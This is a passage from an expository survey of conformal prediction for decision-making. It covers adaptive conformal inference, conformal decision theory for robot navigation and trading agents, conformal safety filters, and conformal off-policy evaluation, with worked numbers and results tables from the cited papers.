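Several of the strategies that Hullman and colleagues formalise can lead to different decisions from the same set. In their example, conditions A, B and C have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a method with 95% coverage produces a set containing B and C. One person gives the set a probability of 95% and divides it between B and C in proportion to their prior probabilities, which makes B 63% likely, C 32% and A 5%. Another ignores A and gives B and C 50% each.

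Suppose treating for B has a loss of 3 if the patient has C, treating for C has a loss of 2 if the patient has B, and the two treatments are equally bad for a patient with A. The first person treats for B, because the expected loss from confusing B and C is 0.95, compared with 1.27 for treating for C. The second treats for C, for an expected loss of 1 instead of 1.5. Someone who follows the worst-case-in-set rule also treats for C. All three know the same coverage level, but it doesn't determine which strategy they should use. The first person also mistakes marginal coverage for a guarantee about this particular set.

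The person may also have information that the model lacks. A doctor who has talked to the patient may know of symptoms that the X-ray doesn't show, and coverage among patients with those symptoms could be much lower than average. If the doctor has no extra information, Hullman and colleagues argue that we should expect automation to produce the best decisions, although concerns about liability may still require a doctor to decide. The case for giving people prediction sets is therefore strongest when they have extra information, which is also when the coverage guarantee describes their situation least well.

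Hullman and colleagues propose that experimenters compare people's decisions with those each strategy would produce. This could show why a set helps or misleads people. Searching for the coverage level that gives the highest accuracy might find one that works only for that task and those participants. They also object to judging decisions by accuracy alone, as both experiments above do, because some errors are worse than others.

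### What coverage by class or group can repair

Some of these problems come from relying on marginal coverage. Defenders of conformal prediction can reply, as Hullman did to Recht, that one can calibrate by class or by group instead. Calibrating by class suits the clinicians who use sets to rule out dangerous conditions, because the sets then include even a rare disease for at least a fraction 1 − α of the patients who have it.

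Straitouri and colleagues warn that a limit on average counterfactual harm may leave large differences between demographic groups. Calibrating their method separately for each group can also limit harm within each one, but a limit of 1% requires at least 99 unaided answers per group. If a group makes up 6.5% of cases, as older people did in the photographs, getting 99 answers for that group takes about 1,500 answers in total.

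The reply doesn't address the finding on disparate impact, because the sets calibrated by group were the ones that made gains less equal. It also doesn't remove the trade-off between accuracy and harm, or settle which label a person should choose from a set. A designer can calibrate only for groups identified in the data, so the calibration can't account for anything a patient first mentions in the consulting room.

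## A robot that adjusts its caution among pedestrians

The methods so far set their level of caution once, from calibration data. This works badly for a robot in a crowd, because what it meets at one moment depends on what happened just before, and the crowd changes during the day. But the robot can see how each of its decisions turned out. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues used this feedback in *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) to adjust a robot's caution while it moves. Their method is based on an earlier one that adjusts prediction sets.

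### Adjusting the coverage level after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, considered predictions made one after another, where the true outcome becomes known before the next prediction. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), builds each prediction set at a working level αₜ instead of α, and then updates that level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − missₜ).

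Here missₜ is 1 if the set left out the true outcome and 0 if it didn't, and η is a step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits undo one miss, so the level stays steady only if about a tenth of the sets miss.

If αₜ falls below 0, the set contains every outcome and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss. The working level therefore never goes more than η outside the range from 0 to 1, which means that hits and misses can't get far out of balance. After T predictions,

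|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η)/(ηT).

This holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary, but the bound takes a long time to become informative. With the values above and α₁ = 0.1, it still allows a miss rate of 28% after 1,000 trading days (about four years) and just under 12% after 10,000 days.

In practice ACI did much better than this. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks at α = 0.1, refitting a simple standard model to the last 1,250 trading days. They measured coverage over moving two-year windows and plotted four stocks for which a fixed α had clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. On those four, ACI's coverage varied no more than it would have if each set had missed independently with probability 10%. ACI also did well on the other eight.

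A larger η speeds up adaptation and tightens the bound, but it also makes the sets swing between too large and too small. Later versions of ACI tune this step size as they run, so the user does not need to know in advance how fast the data will change. The long-run miss rate alone is a poor measure of these swings, because a method that outputs every possible outcome nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time meets a 90% long-run coverage target exactly.

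Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) proved in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that some of this instability is unavoidable. Suppose the data are independent draws. Over a million predictions, ideal sets with a 10% miss rate would miss 100,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of 300. ACI with a constant step size keeps the number of misses within a fixed distance of its target however long it runs, so it has to keep making sets too large or too small to offset random variation. Gui and colleagues showed that any method with so tight a limit can be forced to disagree with the ideal sets in a constant share of predictions. This extra disagreement disappears if the limit may grow at least as fast as √T, where T is the number of predictions. For that case, they give a method that uses ordinary split conformal sets and intervenes only when the number of misses is about to leave the permitted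 range.

### From prediction sets to decisions

A robot can use ACI by planning a path that avoids every position in the pedestrians' prediction sets. But ACI enlarges the sets after any miss, including one about a pedestrian on the far side of the square, and the larger sets may then block the robot's way. Lekeufack and colleagues leave out the sets and adjust the decision itself. Their control parameter λ runs from cautious to aggressive, so a larger λ is more aggressive. It could be the speed of a machine, for example. After each decision the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates

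λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(α − lossₜ).

With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 lowers λ by 0.095 and a step without loss raises it by 0.005, so an error that causes no loss doesn't make the system more cautious.

The guarantee requires the decisions to be "eventually safe". This means that there is a setting λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, whenever λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most α, whatever happens in the world. K can exceed 1 because a moving robot may need several steps to change course. If λ₁ is no lower than λ_safe − η, then for every t from K onwards

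average loss over t steps ≤ α + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

The proof has three steps.

1. Adding up the updates gives λₜ₊₁ = λ₁ + η × (the sum of α − loss over the t steps). Rearranged, this says that the average loss equals α + (λ₁ − λₜ₊₁)/(ηt). The average can be far above α only if λ has fallen a long way.
2. λ never falls below λ_safe − Kη. Suppose it did, and take the first time. One update changes λ by at most η, so λ must have been below λ_safe for each of the K preceding decisions. Their average loss was then at most α, so λ did not fall over those K steps as a whole. It must already have been below λ_safe − Kη when they began, which contradicts this being the first time.
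3. Putting λ_safe − Kη in place of λₜ₊₁ in the first step gives the bound.

The proof doesn't depend on how good the predictions are or how the data arise. Unlike conformal risk control, it also doesn't require the loss to fall steadily as λ becomes more cautious, because it uses only what happens at or below λ_safe.

### How much harm the bound allows

If α = 0.05, λ₁ − λ_safe = 1, η = 0.1 and K = 1, the average loss after 1,000 steps is at most 0.05 + (10 + 1)/1,000 = 0.061, so the total loss is at most 61.

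Those losses can occur close together. If the first 940 steps cause no loss, λ rises by 4.7 and ends up 5.7 above λ_safe. Each loss of 1 then lowers λ by 0.095, so the system can have a loss of 1 at each of the last 60 steps before λ reaches λ_safe. A long period without losses makes this worse because the system becomes steadily more aggressive.

A designer can limit such runs by not letting λ rise above its starting value. The upper bound on the average loss still holds, because the limit can only lower λ. In the example, there can then be at most 11 consecutive losses of 1, and the losses in any 100 consecutive steps add up to at most 16. That is far fewer than 60 in a row, but 11 would still be disastrous if a loss of 1 means hitting somebody.

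If λ_safe causes no loss, setting α to 0 would limit the total loss to 11, however long the robot runs. But λ could then never rise, so every incident would make the robot permanently more cautious.

### The test on one video

Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot that had to cross a busy junction in a video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of overhead recordings of a university campus. The robot repeatedly predicted where the pedestrians would go and chose the path with the lowest score, which combined the distance to its goal with a penalty for being near people. λ was the weight of that penalty, so here, unlike in the theory, a larger λ made the robot more cautious. The loss was the negative of the distance to the nearest person, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 m. λ therefore rose whenever the nearest person was closer than 2 m and fell whenever everyone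 was further away.

They compared this controller with an aggressive planner that ignored people, a conservative planner with a fixed high λ, and a planner that avoided ACI prediction sets with α = 0.01. The fifth column gives the distance below which the robot spent 5% of its time.

| Planner | η | Time to goal | Mean distance | 5% of the time below | Smallest distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
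| Aggressive | – | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 1.3 m | 0.16 m | yes |
| ACI sets | 0 | 27.2 s | 5.2 m | 1.8 m | 0.08 m | yes |
| ACI sets | 0.01 | 26.7 s | 4.6 m | 2.3 m | 0.80 m | yes |
| ACI sets | 0.1 | 24.7 s | 4.8 m | 2.3 m | 0.79 m | yes |
| Controller | 50 | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.9 m | 0.61 m | yes |
| Controller | 100 | 17.4 s | 3.8 m | 1.7 m | 1.14 m | no |
| Controller | 500 | 17.3 s | 4.0 m | 1.7 m | 1.12 m | no |
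| Controller | 1,000 | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.7 m | 1.27 m | no |
| Conservative | – | never | 6.3 m | 3.8 m | 2.27 m | no |

The controller reached the goal in 16 to 20 seconds, compared with 25 to 27 seconds for the planner with ACI sets. At η = 50, the controller kept a mean distance of 3.3 m, well above the target, but still collided. This can happen because time spent far from everybody offsets time spent too close in the average. For example, a robot that is 10 m from the nearest person for one second and touches someone for the next four has an average distance of 2 m.

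Every planner in the table had a mean distance above 3 m, yet five of the nine collided. Even the planner that ignored people averaged twice the target. The 2 m target therefore can't explain why the controller avoided collisions at the higher step sizes. The penalty helped by rising fast enough for the robot to turn away in time. The first step of the proof implies that mean distances this large would have pushed λ far below zero, where the robot is rewarded for approaching people. The software therefore presumably stopped λ from falling that low.

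The evidence is thin, since each row is a single run of less than half a minute with the same start and goal. The test was also unfair to the ACI planner in one respect. When its prediction sets grew so large that no path was left, the robot stopped, and pedestrians sometimes walked into it. The pedestrians' movements came from video recorded without the robot, so they couldn't step around it as people near a real robot probably would.

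### A conveyor belt and a trading agent

The other two experiments were simulations. In one, a robot picked items off a conveyor belt whose speed, λ, ranged from 0 to 1. It attempted 10√λ grasps per step on average, and each failed with probability 0.2λ. The controller was not given either formula and had to keep the failure rate at 5%. The right speed is 0.25, which gives about 4.75 successful grasps per step. Full speed would give 8, but 20% of attempts would fail. Over 1,000 simulations of 2,000 steps, the controller's average failure rate never went above 5%, and it performed as well as a planner given the right speed from the start. Two standard learning algorithms, one maximising successes and the other minimising failures, both exceeded 5%.

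In the other simulation, an agent decided every hour for five years whether to trade a stock. It bought if its interval for the next return lay entirely above zero, sold short if the interval lay entirely below, and otherwise did nothing. λ set the width of the interval. The loss included only money lost on bad trades and was limited to 25% a year. Over 100 runs, the controller kept to the limit both with useful predictions (a correlation of 0.1 with the true returns) and with misleading ones (−0.05). With the useful predictions, its returns were second only to those of an agent that traded on every prediction, which exceeded the loss limit.

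With the misleading predictions, the controller still lost about as much on bad trades as the limit allowed, because the update rule keeps raising λ as long as losses stay below α. If λ stays within a fixed range, the average loss therefore approaches α. A human trader with worthless predictions would stop trading, but the controller keeps trading with an average loss near α, whether or not there is anything to gain.

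### What "any data sequence" requires

Lekeufack and colleagues' proof assumes that decisions are eventually safe, which is a strong assumption about the world. They say that their guarantees hold "without any assumptions on the world model whatsoever", but this is true of the proof only once that condition is met. Prediction sets meet it automatically, because a set that contains every outcome never misses, but decisions may not. In the paper's main experiment, no setting of λ keeps a robot 2 m from pedestrians who are free to walk up to it, so the bound can't hold for every possible crowd. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that a safe decision may not exist and that finding one takes knowledge of the domain.

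Designers can sometimes build the fallback into the system. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, start from a baseline action such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. Several scoring functions rate every possible action, and an action's penalty is the total amount by which its scores differ from the baseline's. The system chooses the action with the highest utility minus λ times its penalty. Here a larger λ makes the system more cautious, so the update works in the opposite direction. If an action has a utility 2 higher than the baseline and a penalty of 0.5, the system prefers the baseline once λ exceeds 4. With finitely many situations and actions, some λ is large enough to make the system choose the baseline everywhere. This works only if every action with higher utility than the baseline differs from it in at least one score, since λ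 has no effect on an action whose penalty is zero. The baseline must also be harmless, so doing nothing would not be a suitable baseline for a car on a motorway.

The system must also observe its loss after each decision. A robot can measure its distance from people immediately, but a hospital may not learn for months whether a treatment did harm, and it would keep treating patients at the old λ in the meantime. Feedback can also be incomplete. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) addresses this for prediction sets by treating each candidate threshold as an option in a bandit problem, where one learns mainly about the options one tries. It proves that any algorithm that learns well enough in this setting reaches the target coverage in the long run.

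The bound also includes early harm. A designer who knows λ_safe can nearly remove it by starting there, which lowers the bound in the earlier example from 0.061 to 0.051. The update rule doesn't require knowing λ_safe, which is one of its advantages, but a designer who doesn't know it can't calculate how much early harm to expect.

Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average loss. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that conformal decision theory doesn't work for tail averages, and proposes another online method that controls them. Lekeufack and colleagues also note that they guarantee nothing about utility, which means a robot that never leaves its starting point can satisfy the bound.

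### Loosening and tightening a collision constraint

In *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, Huriot and Sibai (2024) applied conformal decision theory to a constraint instead of a penalty. Engineers often keep robots safe with a control barrier function, whose value is positive while the robot is safely away from another agent. The constraint lets this value fall only slowly as it approaches zero, so it never reaches zero if the robot always obeys the constraint. But the robot has to predict how the other agent will move, and a wrong prediction can make an unsafe movement appear to satisfy the constraint.

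Huriot and Sibai add λ to the constraint, so a larger λ loosens it. At regular intervals the robot observes where the pedestrians went and calculates how much looser its constraint was than the true one, in the worst case over the interval and all nearby pedestrians. The loss is this gap, rescaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. A negative target makes the robot's constraint stricter than the true one on average. The bound has the same form as before, with K = 1, if prediction errors are bounded and the robot always has a movement that satisfies the constraint.

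They tested the method on the same collection of campus videos. The results for one scene were as follows.

| Target average loss | Measured average loss | Time to goal | Video frames in collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.395 | 19.2 s | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.187 | 19.2 s | 0 |
| 0 | 0.008 | 19.2 s | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.201 | 18.6 s | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.401 | 14.6 s | 18 |
| No adjustment | – | 13.9 s | 14 |

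The average loss was within 0.014 of its target every time, but the number of collisions didn't closely follow the loss. The robot spent four frames in collision with a target of 0 and none with the looser target of 0.2. Even with perfect predictions and no adjustment, it spent 13 frames in collision because it couldn't follow its commanded speed exactly.

In a second scene, used by Lekeufack and colleagues, the target was −0.25. Shorter intervals and a larger step size generally helped, and the best combination reduced the number of frames in collision from 13 to 2. With still larger step sizes, the constraint sometimes became so strict that no movement satisfied it. Huriot and Sibai state that their approach does not guarantee collision avoidance.

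### Correcting more strongly after serious harm

ACI makes the same correction after a near miss as after a crash. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness". Their system predicts how far each action would leave it from violating a safety limit, and acts only if this margin is at least as large as a calibrated allowance for prediction error. It uses the ACI update, but replaces the miss indicator with

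miss × (1 + v × cost),

where the cost, between 0 and 1, measures how badly the system violated the limit, and v is a weight chosen by the designer. With v = 10, a miss that leads to the worst possible violation counts as 11 misses.

The long-run average of this quantity is α. A violation can happen only when the prediction error exceeds the allowance, so every violation is a miss. The system therefore violates the limit in at most a fraction α of steps in the long run. The average cost is at most α/v, or 0.01 if α = 0.1 and v = 10. Both results require that an acceptable action exist at every step, and Wu and colleagues suggest a backup such as emergency braking to provide one.

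In tests on four simulated control problems, the method had fewer and less severe violations than ACI at the same α, but the two methods can differ in how cautious they are at the same α. The following results are from MountainCar, in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Lower values are better in every column after the second.

| Method | α | Steps with a violation | Average cost (thousandths) | Task score |
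|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACI | 0.1 | 5.98% | 3.76 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.79 | −1.91 |
| ACI | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.23 | −1.94 |

At α = 0.1, the cost-aware method reduced violations by about three quarters but did somewhat worse at the task. Ordinary ACI with α = 0.01 was better on all three measures, so on this problem a designer could have got the same benefit by choosing a smaller α. Unlike ACI, the cost-aware method lets the designer set a limit on the average cost separately from the limit on frequency.

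Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, update at every step the criterion for switching a robot from its ordinary policy to a safer one. A learned function estimates how safe the ordinary policy's next action is. The system records how much this function has overestimated safety, subtracts a quantile of those errors from the new estimate, and switches to the safer policy if the result is too low. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) sets the quantile. In two simulated driving tasks, this method led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold, especially in conditions unlike the training data.

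The robot never observes its true safety. It checks each estimate against a later estimate from the same learned function, so both may be wrong if the function is wrong about a whole type of situation. The fallback is only the safest policy found using that function, with no proof that it is safe. Huriot and colleagues therefore call their guarantee soft.

### Calibrating before the robot sets out

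All these online methods give guarantees about an average over time. A guarantee for the next case requires calibration in advance. Lekeufack and colleagues describe an offline version of their method that provides such a guarantee. It uses conformal risk control (see "Limiting missed polyp tissue with conformal risk control") to set λ from recorded situations that are exchangeable with the new one, which keeps the expected loss in the new situation at or below α.

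The hospital could compute the loss at every λ from the same polyp image, because marking more pixels doesn't change the polyp. But a robot's decisions affect what happens next, and the offline version requires the loss that each recorded situation would have produced at values of λ the robot didn't use. A factory that always ran its belt at a speed of 0.25 has no record of how many grasps would have failed at 0.5. A simulator can supply these losses, but they are only as accurate as the simulation. In a replayed video, for example, the pedestrians walk the same paths whatever the robot does. The online version avoids this problem because it uses only the loss from the decision the robot actually made.

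A designer can also calibrate on whole runs, as KnowNo did with whole tasks. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) gives conditions under which a controller with a calibrated margin for model errors stays within its safe region at every moment of a new run, with probability at least 1 − α. At α = 0.05, at least 95% of runs would have no violations, which is much closer to what a pedestrian would want than an average distance. But the calibration runs and the new run must come from the same distribution, so the designer has to finalize the controller before collecting the calibration runs.

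This makes it hard to use the calibration results. If the runs show that the controller needs a larger margin, adding it changes how the robot moves, so the robot encounters different errors from those in the calibration runs. The paper constructs a simple system in which a controller that uses the newly calibrated margin leaves the safe region with probability 1.

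## Judging a new policy from records of an old one

Records of past decisions are more useful for judging alternatives if the system that made them varied its choices, which the factory with its fixed belt speed did not. For example, if a website picks its recommendations partly at random, its logs contain some evidence about how another way of picking them would perform. Off-policy evaluation means judging a new policy, called the target policy, from records produced by an old one, called the behaviour policy.

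In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022) adapted conformal prediction to this problem. For each user, their method, COPP, outputs a prediction set that should contain the outcome under the target policy with probability at least 1 − α. They tested it on the Microsoft Ranking dataset, which has 30,000 user-website pairs, each with a relevance score from 0 to 4. They drew five websites for each user, and a policy recommended one of them. The behaviour policy assigned probability 0.5 to the site that a trained classifier rated highest and 0.125 to each of the other four. The target policies assigned the top-rated site probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5.

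### Why a new policy breaks exchangeability

Changing the policy changes which site users see, and so how likely the recommended site is to be relevant. The users and how relevant a given site is to them stay the same. Suppose that for one user the top-rated site has an 80% chance of being relevant and each of the others has a 20% chance. The behaviour policy picks the top-rated site half the time, so its recommendation has a 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% chance of being relevant. Under a target policy that picks the top-rated site only a tenth of the time, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%.

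A relevant recommendation is therefore 0.52 times as probable under the target policy as under the behaviour policy, and an irrelevant one is 1.48 times as probable. The calibration scores come from the behaviour policy and the new score from the target policy, so the new score is no longer equally likely to hold each rank.

### Weighting the calibration scores

The standard correction comes from Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. They considered cases where the inputs change but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. In their method, weighted conformal prediction, each calibration example counts in proportion to its likelihood ratio w, which is how many times more probable the example is under the new distribution than under the old one. Calibration example i gets the share

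wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_new).

The new example's share is w_new divided by the same total. Its score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The threshold is the smallest score for which the shares of all examples scoring at or below it add up to at least 1 − α.

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. With 100 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 91st smallest score. If the new example's weight rises to 11 and the calibration weights stay at 1, the threshold is the largest of the 100 scores. At a weight of 12, the new example has 12/112, or 10.7%, of the total weight. That leaves less than 90% for the calibration scores, so the threshold and the interval are infinite. When an example is 12 times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, the calibration data contain too few examples like it for a finite interval with a 90%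 guarantee.

The proof modifies the rank argument. Suppose we know the n + 1 examples but not which one is new. If example i is the new one, the joint probability is the product of all the examples' probabilities under the old distribution, multiplied by wᵢ. The product is the same for every i, so the probability that example i is the new one is proportional to wᵢ. The new score is therefore a random draw from the n + 1 scores with the shares given above, and it exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. Treating the new score as infinite can only raise the threshold, so the bound still holds.

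Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They drew test examples so that some kinds of measurement were more common than in the calibration data, and repeated this 5,000 times with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of unshifted test examples but only 82.2% of shifted ones. Weighting by the true ratios raised coverage of the shifted examples to 90.8%.

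The weighted coverage varied more from trial to trial because a few heavily weighted examples largely determined the threshold. A common measure of this concentration is the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). If 90 of 100 examples each have weight 0.5 and the other 10 each have weight 5.5, the effective sample size is only about 31.

### The method for a single decision

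COPP uses the same weighting, but with a ratio of outcome probabilities. For a user x and an outcome y, the weight w(x, y) is the probability of y under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. In the earlier example, the weights were 0.52 and 1.48. The method has five steps.

1. Split the records into a training part and a calibration part.
2. On the training part, fit a model of the outcome for each user and action. If the behaviour policy is unknown, estimate that too.
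3. Estimate w(x, y) by drawing actions from each policy, averaging the model's probability of y over each set of draws, and dividing the target policy's average by the behaviour policy's.
4. Compute the score and weight of every calibration record.
5. For a new user, try each possible outcome y. Compute its weight, find the weighted threshold, and keep y if its score is no higher.

The weight depends on the outcome y, so the threshold differs between candidate outcomes. A very large weight for one outcome therefore keeps that outcome in the set whatever its score, without making the whole set infinite. For continuous outcomes, Taufiq and colleagues tried a grid of 100 values.

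With the true weights, coverage is at least 1 − α under the target policy. Like ordinary marginal coverage, this is an average over users and draws of the calibration records.

### What the records must contain

The guarantee assumes no hidden confounding, meaning that the behaviour policy chose its actions using only information in the records. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, gives the example of doctors, who may consider conditions that nobody wrote down. If they gave a strong drug mainly to patients who looked frail, the drug's recorded results would be worse than its results in typical patients, and no weighting by recorded features could correct this. The assumption is easier to defend for a website whose recommendations come entirely from software that logs its inputs.

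The second assumption, overlap, is that every outcome possible under the target policy is also possible under the behaviour policy. In practice the actions have to overlap too. If the old policy never recommended a certain site, the true weights can still exist, because users' ratings of other sites may cover the whole range from 0 to 4. But the records contain no ratings of that site, so the estimated weights depend on the model's extrapolation. The resulting prediction set gives no indication of this.

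### The cost of estimated weights

In most applications the weights are estimates. Let Δ_w be half the average absolute difference between the estimated and true weights, where the average is over cases produced by the behaviour policy. Taufiq and colleagues prove that coverage under the target policy is then at least

1 − α − Δ_w.

If the estimated weights are wrong by 0.2 on average, Δ_w is 0.1, and sets with a nominal coverage of 90% have a guaranteed coverage of only 80%. This is because the estimated weights, once scaled to average 1, are exactly right for some other distribution of outcomes. The sets have 90% coverage under that distribution, and the probability it gives any event differs from the true probability by at most Δ_w.

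A user can't calculate Δ_w without knowing the true weights. The same difficulty affects weighted conformal prediction in general, as *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out, because correct coverage requires likelihood ratios that are exact or well approximated. (The section "What happens to the guarantees when the data change" covers shifts whose ratios are unknown.)

### Results for one decision

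Taufiq and colleagues first used synthetic data with four possible actions and known true distributions. They calibrated on 5,000 records, aimed for 90% coverage and averaged the results over ten runs. The table compares two target policies, one identical to the behaviour policy and the other the most different from it that they tried.

| Method | Coverage, same policy | Coverage, most different policy | Length, same policy | Length, most different policy |
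|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPP | 0.90 | 0.91 | 9.08 | 9.97 |
| Uncorrected conformal prediction | 0.90 | 0.85 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Importance sampling | 0.89 | 0.94 | 24.14 | 43.12 |
| Outcome model alone | 0.90 | 0.87 | 8.78 | 8.33 |
| All actions combined | 0.96 | 0.96 | 10.66 | 11.40 |

Without the correction, coverage fell to 85% as the policies diverged, while COPP's coverage stayed at 90% to 91% because its intervals grew about 10% longer. With the true weights, COPP's intervals for the most different policy averaged 9.59 in length, so errors in the weights accounted for some of the increase in length.

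The importance-sampling baseline weights each recorded outcome by the policy ratio, which is the probability of the recorded action under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. It then takes the 5% and 95% quantiles of the weighted outcomes. For the target policy that differed most from the behaviour policy, its intervals were more than four times as long as COPP's. However, the baseline gives every user the same interval, which must account for differences between users as well as the uncertainty about each one. Much of COPP's advantage therefore comes from using each user's features.

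The last method in the table makes a separate interval for each action and combines them. It doesn't account for how often the target policy takes each action, so its intervals contain the outcome more often than they need to. But they were only 14% longer than COPP's for the target policy that differed most from the old one, which might be acceptable to someone who doesn't trust the estimated weights.

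On the Microsoft data, COPP's coverage stayed between 89% and 91% for all five target policies. Without correction, coverage rose from 91% to 96% as the target policy moved away from the behaviour policy, so the prediction sets became too cautious. This happens when the new policy makes the outcomes already in the sets more common. Ignoring a change of policy can therefore make coverage too high or too low, and we can't tell which from the old policy's coverage.

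Both tests had some conditions that favoured COPP. The Microsoft data contain a relevance score for every pair, so Taufiq and colleagues could simulate the logs and rule out hidden confounding. In the synthetic test, the outcomes were normally distributed, as the outcome model assumed.

### Weights that don't need an outcome model

COPP needs a model of the outcomes to calculate its weights, and a perfect model would make conformal prediction unnecessary. Taufiq and colleagues reply that coverage depends on the model only through the weights, so errors in it should matter less. The table supports this, since the outcome model alone gave 87% coverage and COPP gave 91%. A worse model can still cause COPP to fail. In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022) added random noise to the outcome model in a simulation, and weighting of this kind no longer reached its target coverage.

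Their own method uses only the two policies to select records. Suppose the behaviour policy takes one action 80% of the time and a second action 20% of the time, while the target policy takes each half the time. The policy ratios are 0.625 and 2.5. For each record, the method draws a pseudo-action with probabilities proportional to these ratios, here 20% and 80%, and keeps the record only if the pseudo-action matches the recorded action. It keeps 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of all records with the first action and 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% with the second, so the two actions are equally common among the kept records, as they are under the target policy. Drawing the pseudo-actions from the target policy would not work, because four fifths of the kept records would still have the first action.

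The method keeps more records for some kinds of user than for others, so it also needs weights to correct the mix of users. These weights depend only on the policies. If the behaviour policy is known, as it is when software made the choices, coverage is at least 1 − α for any number of records, however bad the outcome model is.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to an experiment on a short-video platform. The company wanted to show only some users a pop-up encouraging them to use the search function. The data came from two million daily users, and the outcome was how often each user searched afterwards. Four versions of the method had coverage between 89.6% and 91.0%, against a target of 90%.

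The method requires a finite list of actions, so it couldn't handle a continuous drug dose. It also discards many records (68% in the example with two actions). One version instead keeps every calibration record and weights each by its chance of being selected. This version worked much better when discarding would have left few records.

### A guarantee for the records at hand

A company has only one set of logs, so it may want a guarantee for those particular logs. In *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, Wan, Li and Wu (2025) guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the logs, their intervals have a miss rate of at most α under the target policy.

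They keep each record with probability equal to its policy ratio divided by B, the largest policy ratio for any user and action. In the example with two actions, B is 2.5, so they would keep a quarter of the records with the first action and all of those with the second. The kept records are independent draws from the distribution under the target policy and need no further weights.

The threshold comes from the binomial distribution. With 200 kept calibration records, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the method allows at most 14 misses, while split conformal prediction would allow 19. The stricter limit makes the intervals longer. In simulations with α = 0.2, Wan and colleagues found that the length grew only moderately even when they lowered δ to 0.01.

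In these simulations, COPP generally fell short of its target because its outcome model had the wrong shape. The methods that selected records reached the target in most cases. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' method, this one also works for continuous actions.

Its main weakness is that it keeps only 1/B of the records on average. If B is 50, about 200 of 10,000 records are left. One type of user for whom the old policy almost never took a certain action can make B large, which reduces the sample for everybody. B can also be infinite, when the ratio has no upper limit. In the simulations, B was finite because the new policy chose from a narrower range of actions than the old one. B would have been infinite if the two policies had been swapped.

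If the behaviour policy is unknown, errors in the estimated ratios add to the miss rate here too. Wan and colleagues derive an explicit limit on this increase when the true behaviour policy is one of a finite list of candidates. With 100 candidates, ratios up to 2.5 and 10,000 records for choosing between them, the limit is almost 0.2 (with 95% confidence in the estimate). Guarantees for policy evaluation are therefore much stronger if the old system recorded the probability of each action at the time it acted.

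### Sequences of decisions

In many problems an action also changes what happens next, as when a doctor adjusts a treatment over several visits or a shop reorders stock every day. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) extended COPP to sequences of actions. Each calibration example is a whole run of H steps, where the input x is the starting state and the outcome y is the total reward.

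The probability of a run depends on the policy and on how the world responds to each action. Those responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio, leaving the product of the policy ratios at each step. This product can become very large or very small even when the policies are similar. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the target policy chooses the first 60% of the time. Each step then multiplies the ratio by 1.2 or 0.8. A run that takes the first action 20 times has a ratio of about 38, while a run that takes each action ten times has a ratio of about 0.66.

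The effective sample size after 20 steps is about 46% of the number of runs, which is workable. But if the target policy prefers the first action 90% to 10%, the effective sample size falls to about one for every 20,000 runs. Researchers call this loss over many steps the curse of horizon. The selection method by Zhang and colleagues has the same problem. If it keeps 32% of records at each decision, it keeps 0.3% of runs after five decisions.

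The weight w(x, y) is the average of these products over all runs of the behaviour policy that start in x and end with a total of y. It varies less than the products do, but it must still be estimated. Foffano and colleagues found that COPP's method of simulating outcomes from a model didn't work for sequences. Training a neural network to predict the products was also difficult, because most of them are near zero and a few are enormous. In their experiments, they instead averaged the products over training runs with the same start and total. This requires few enough starting states and totals for each combination to occur many times.

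### Moving the interval to the new policy

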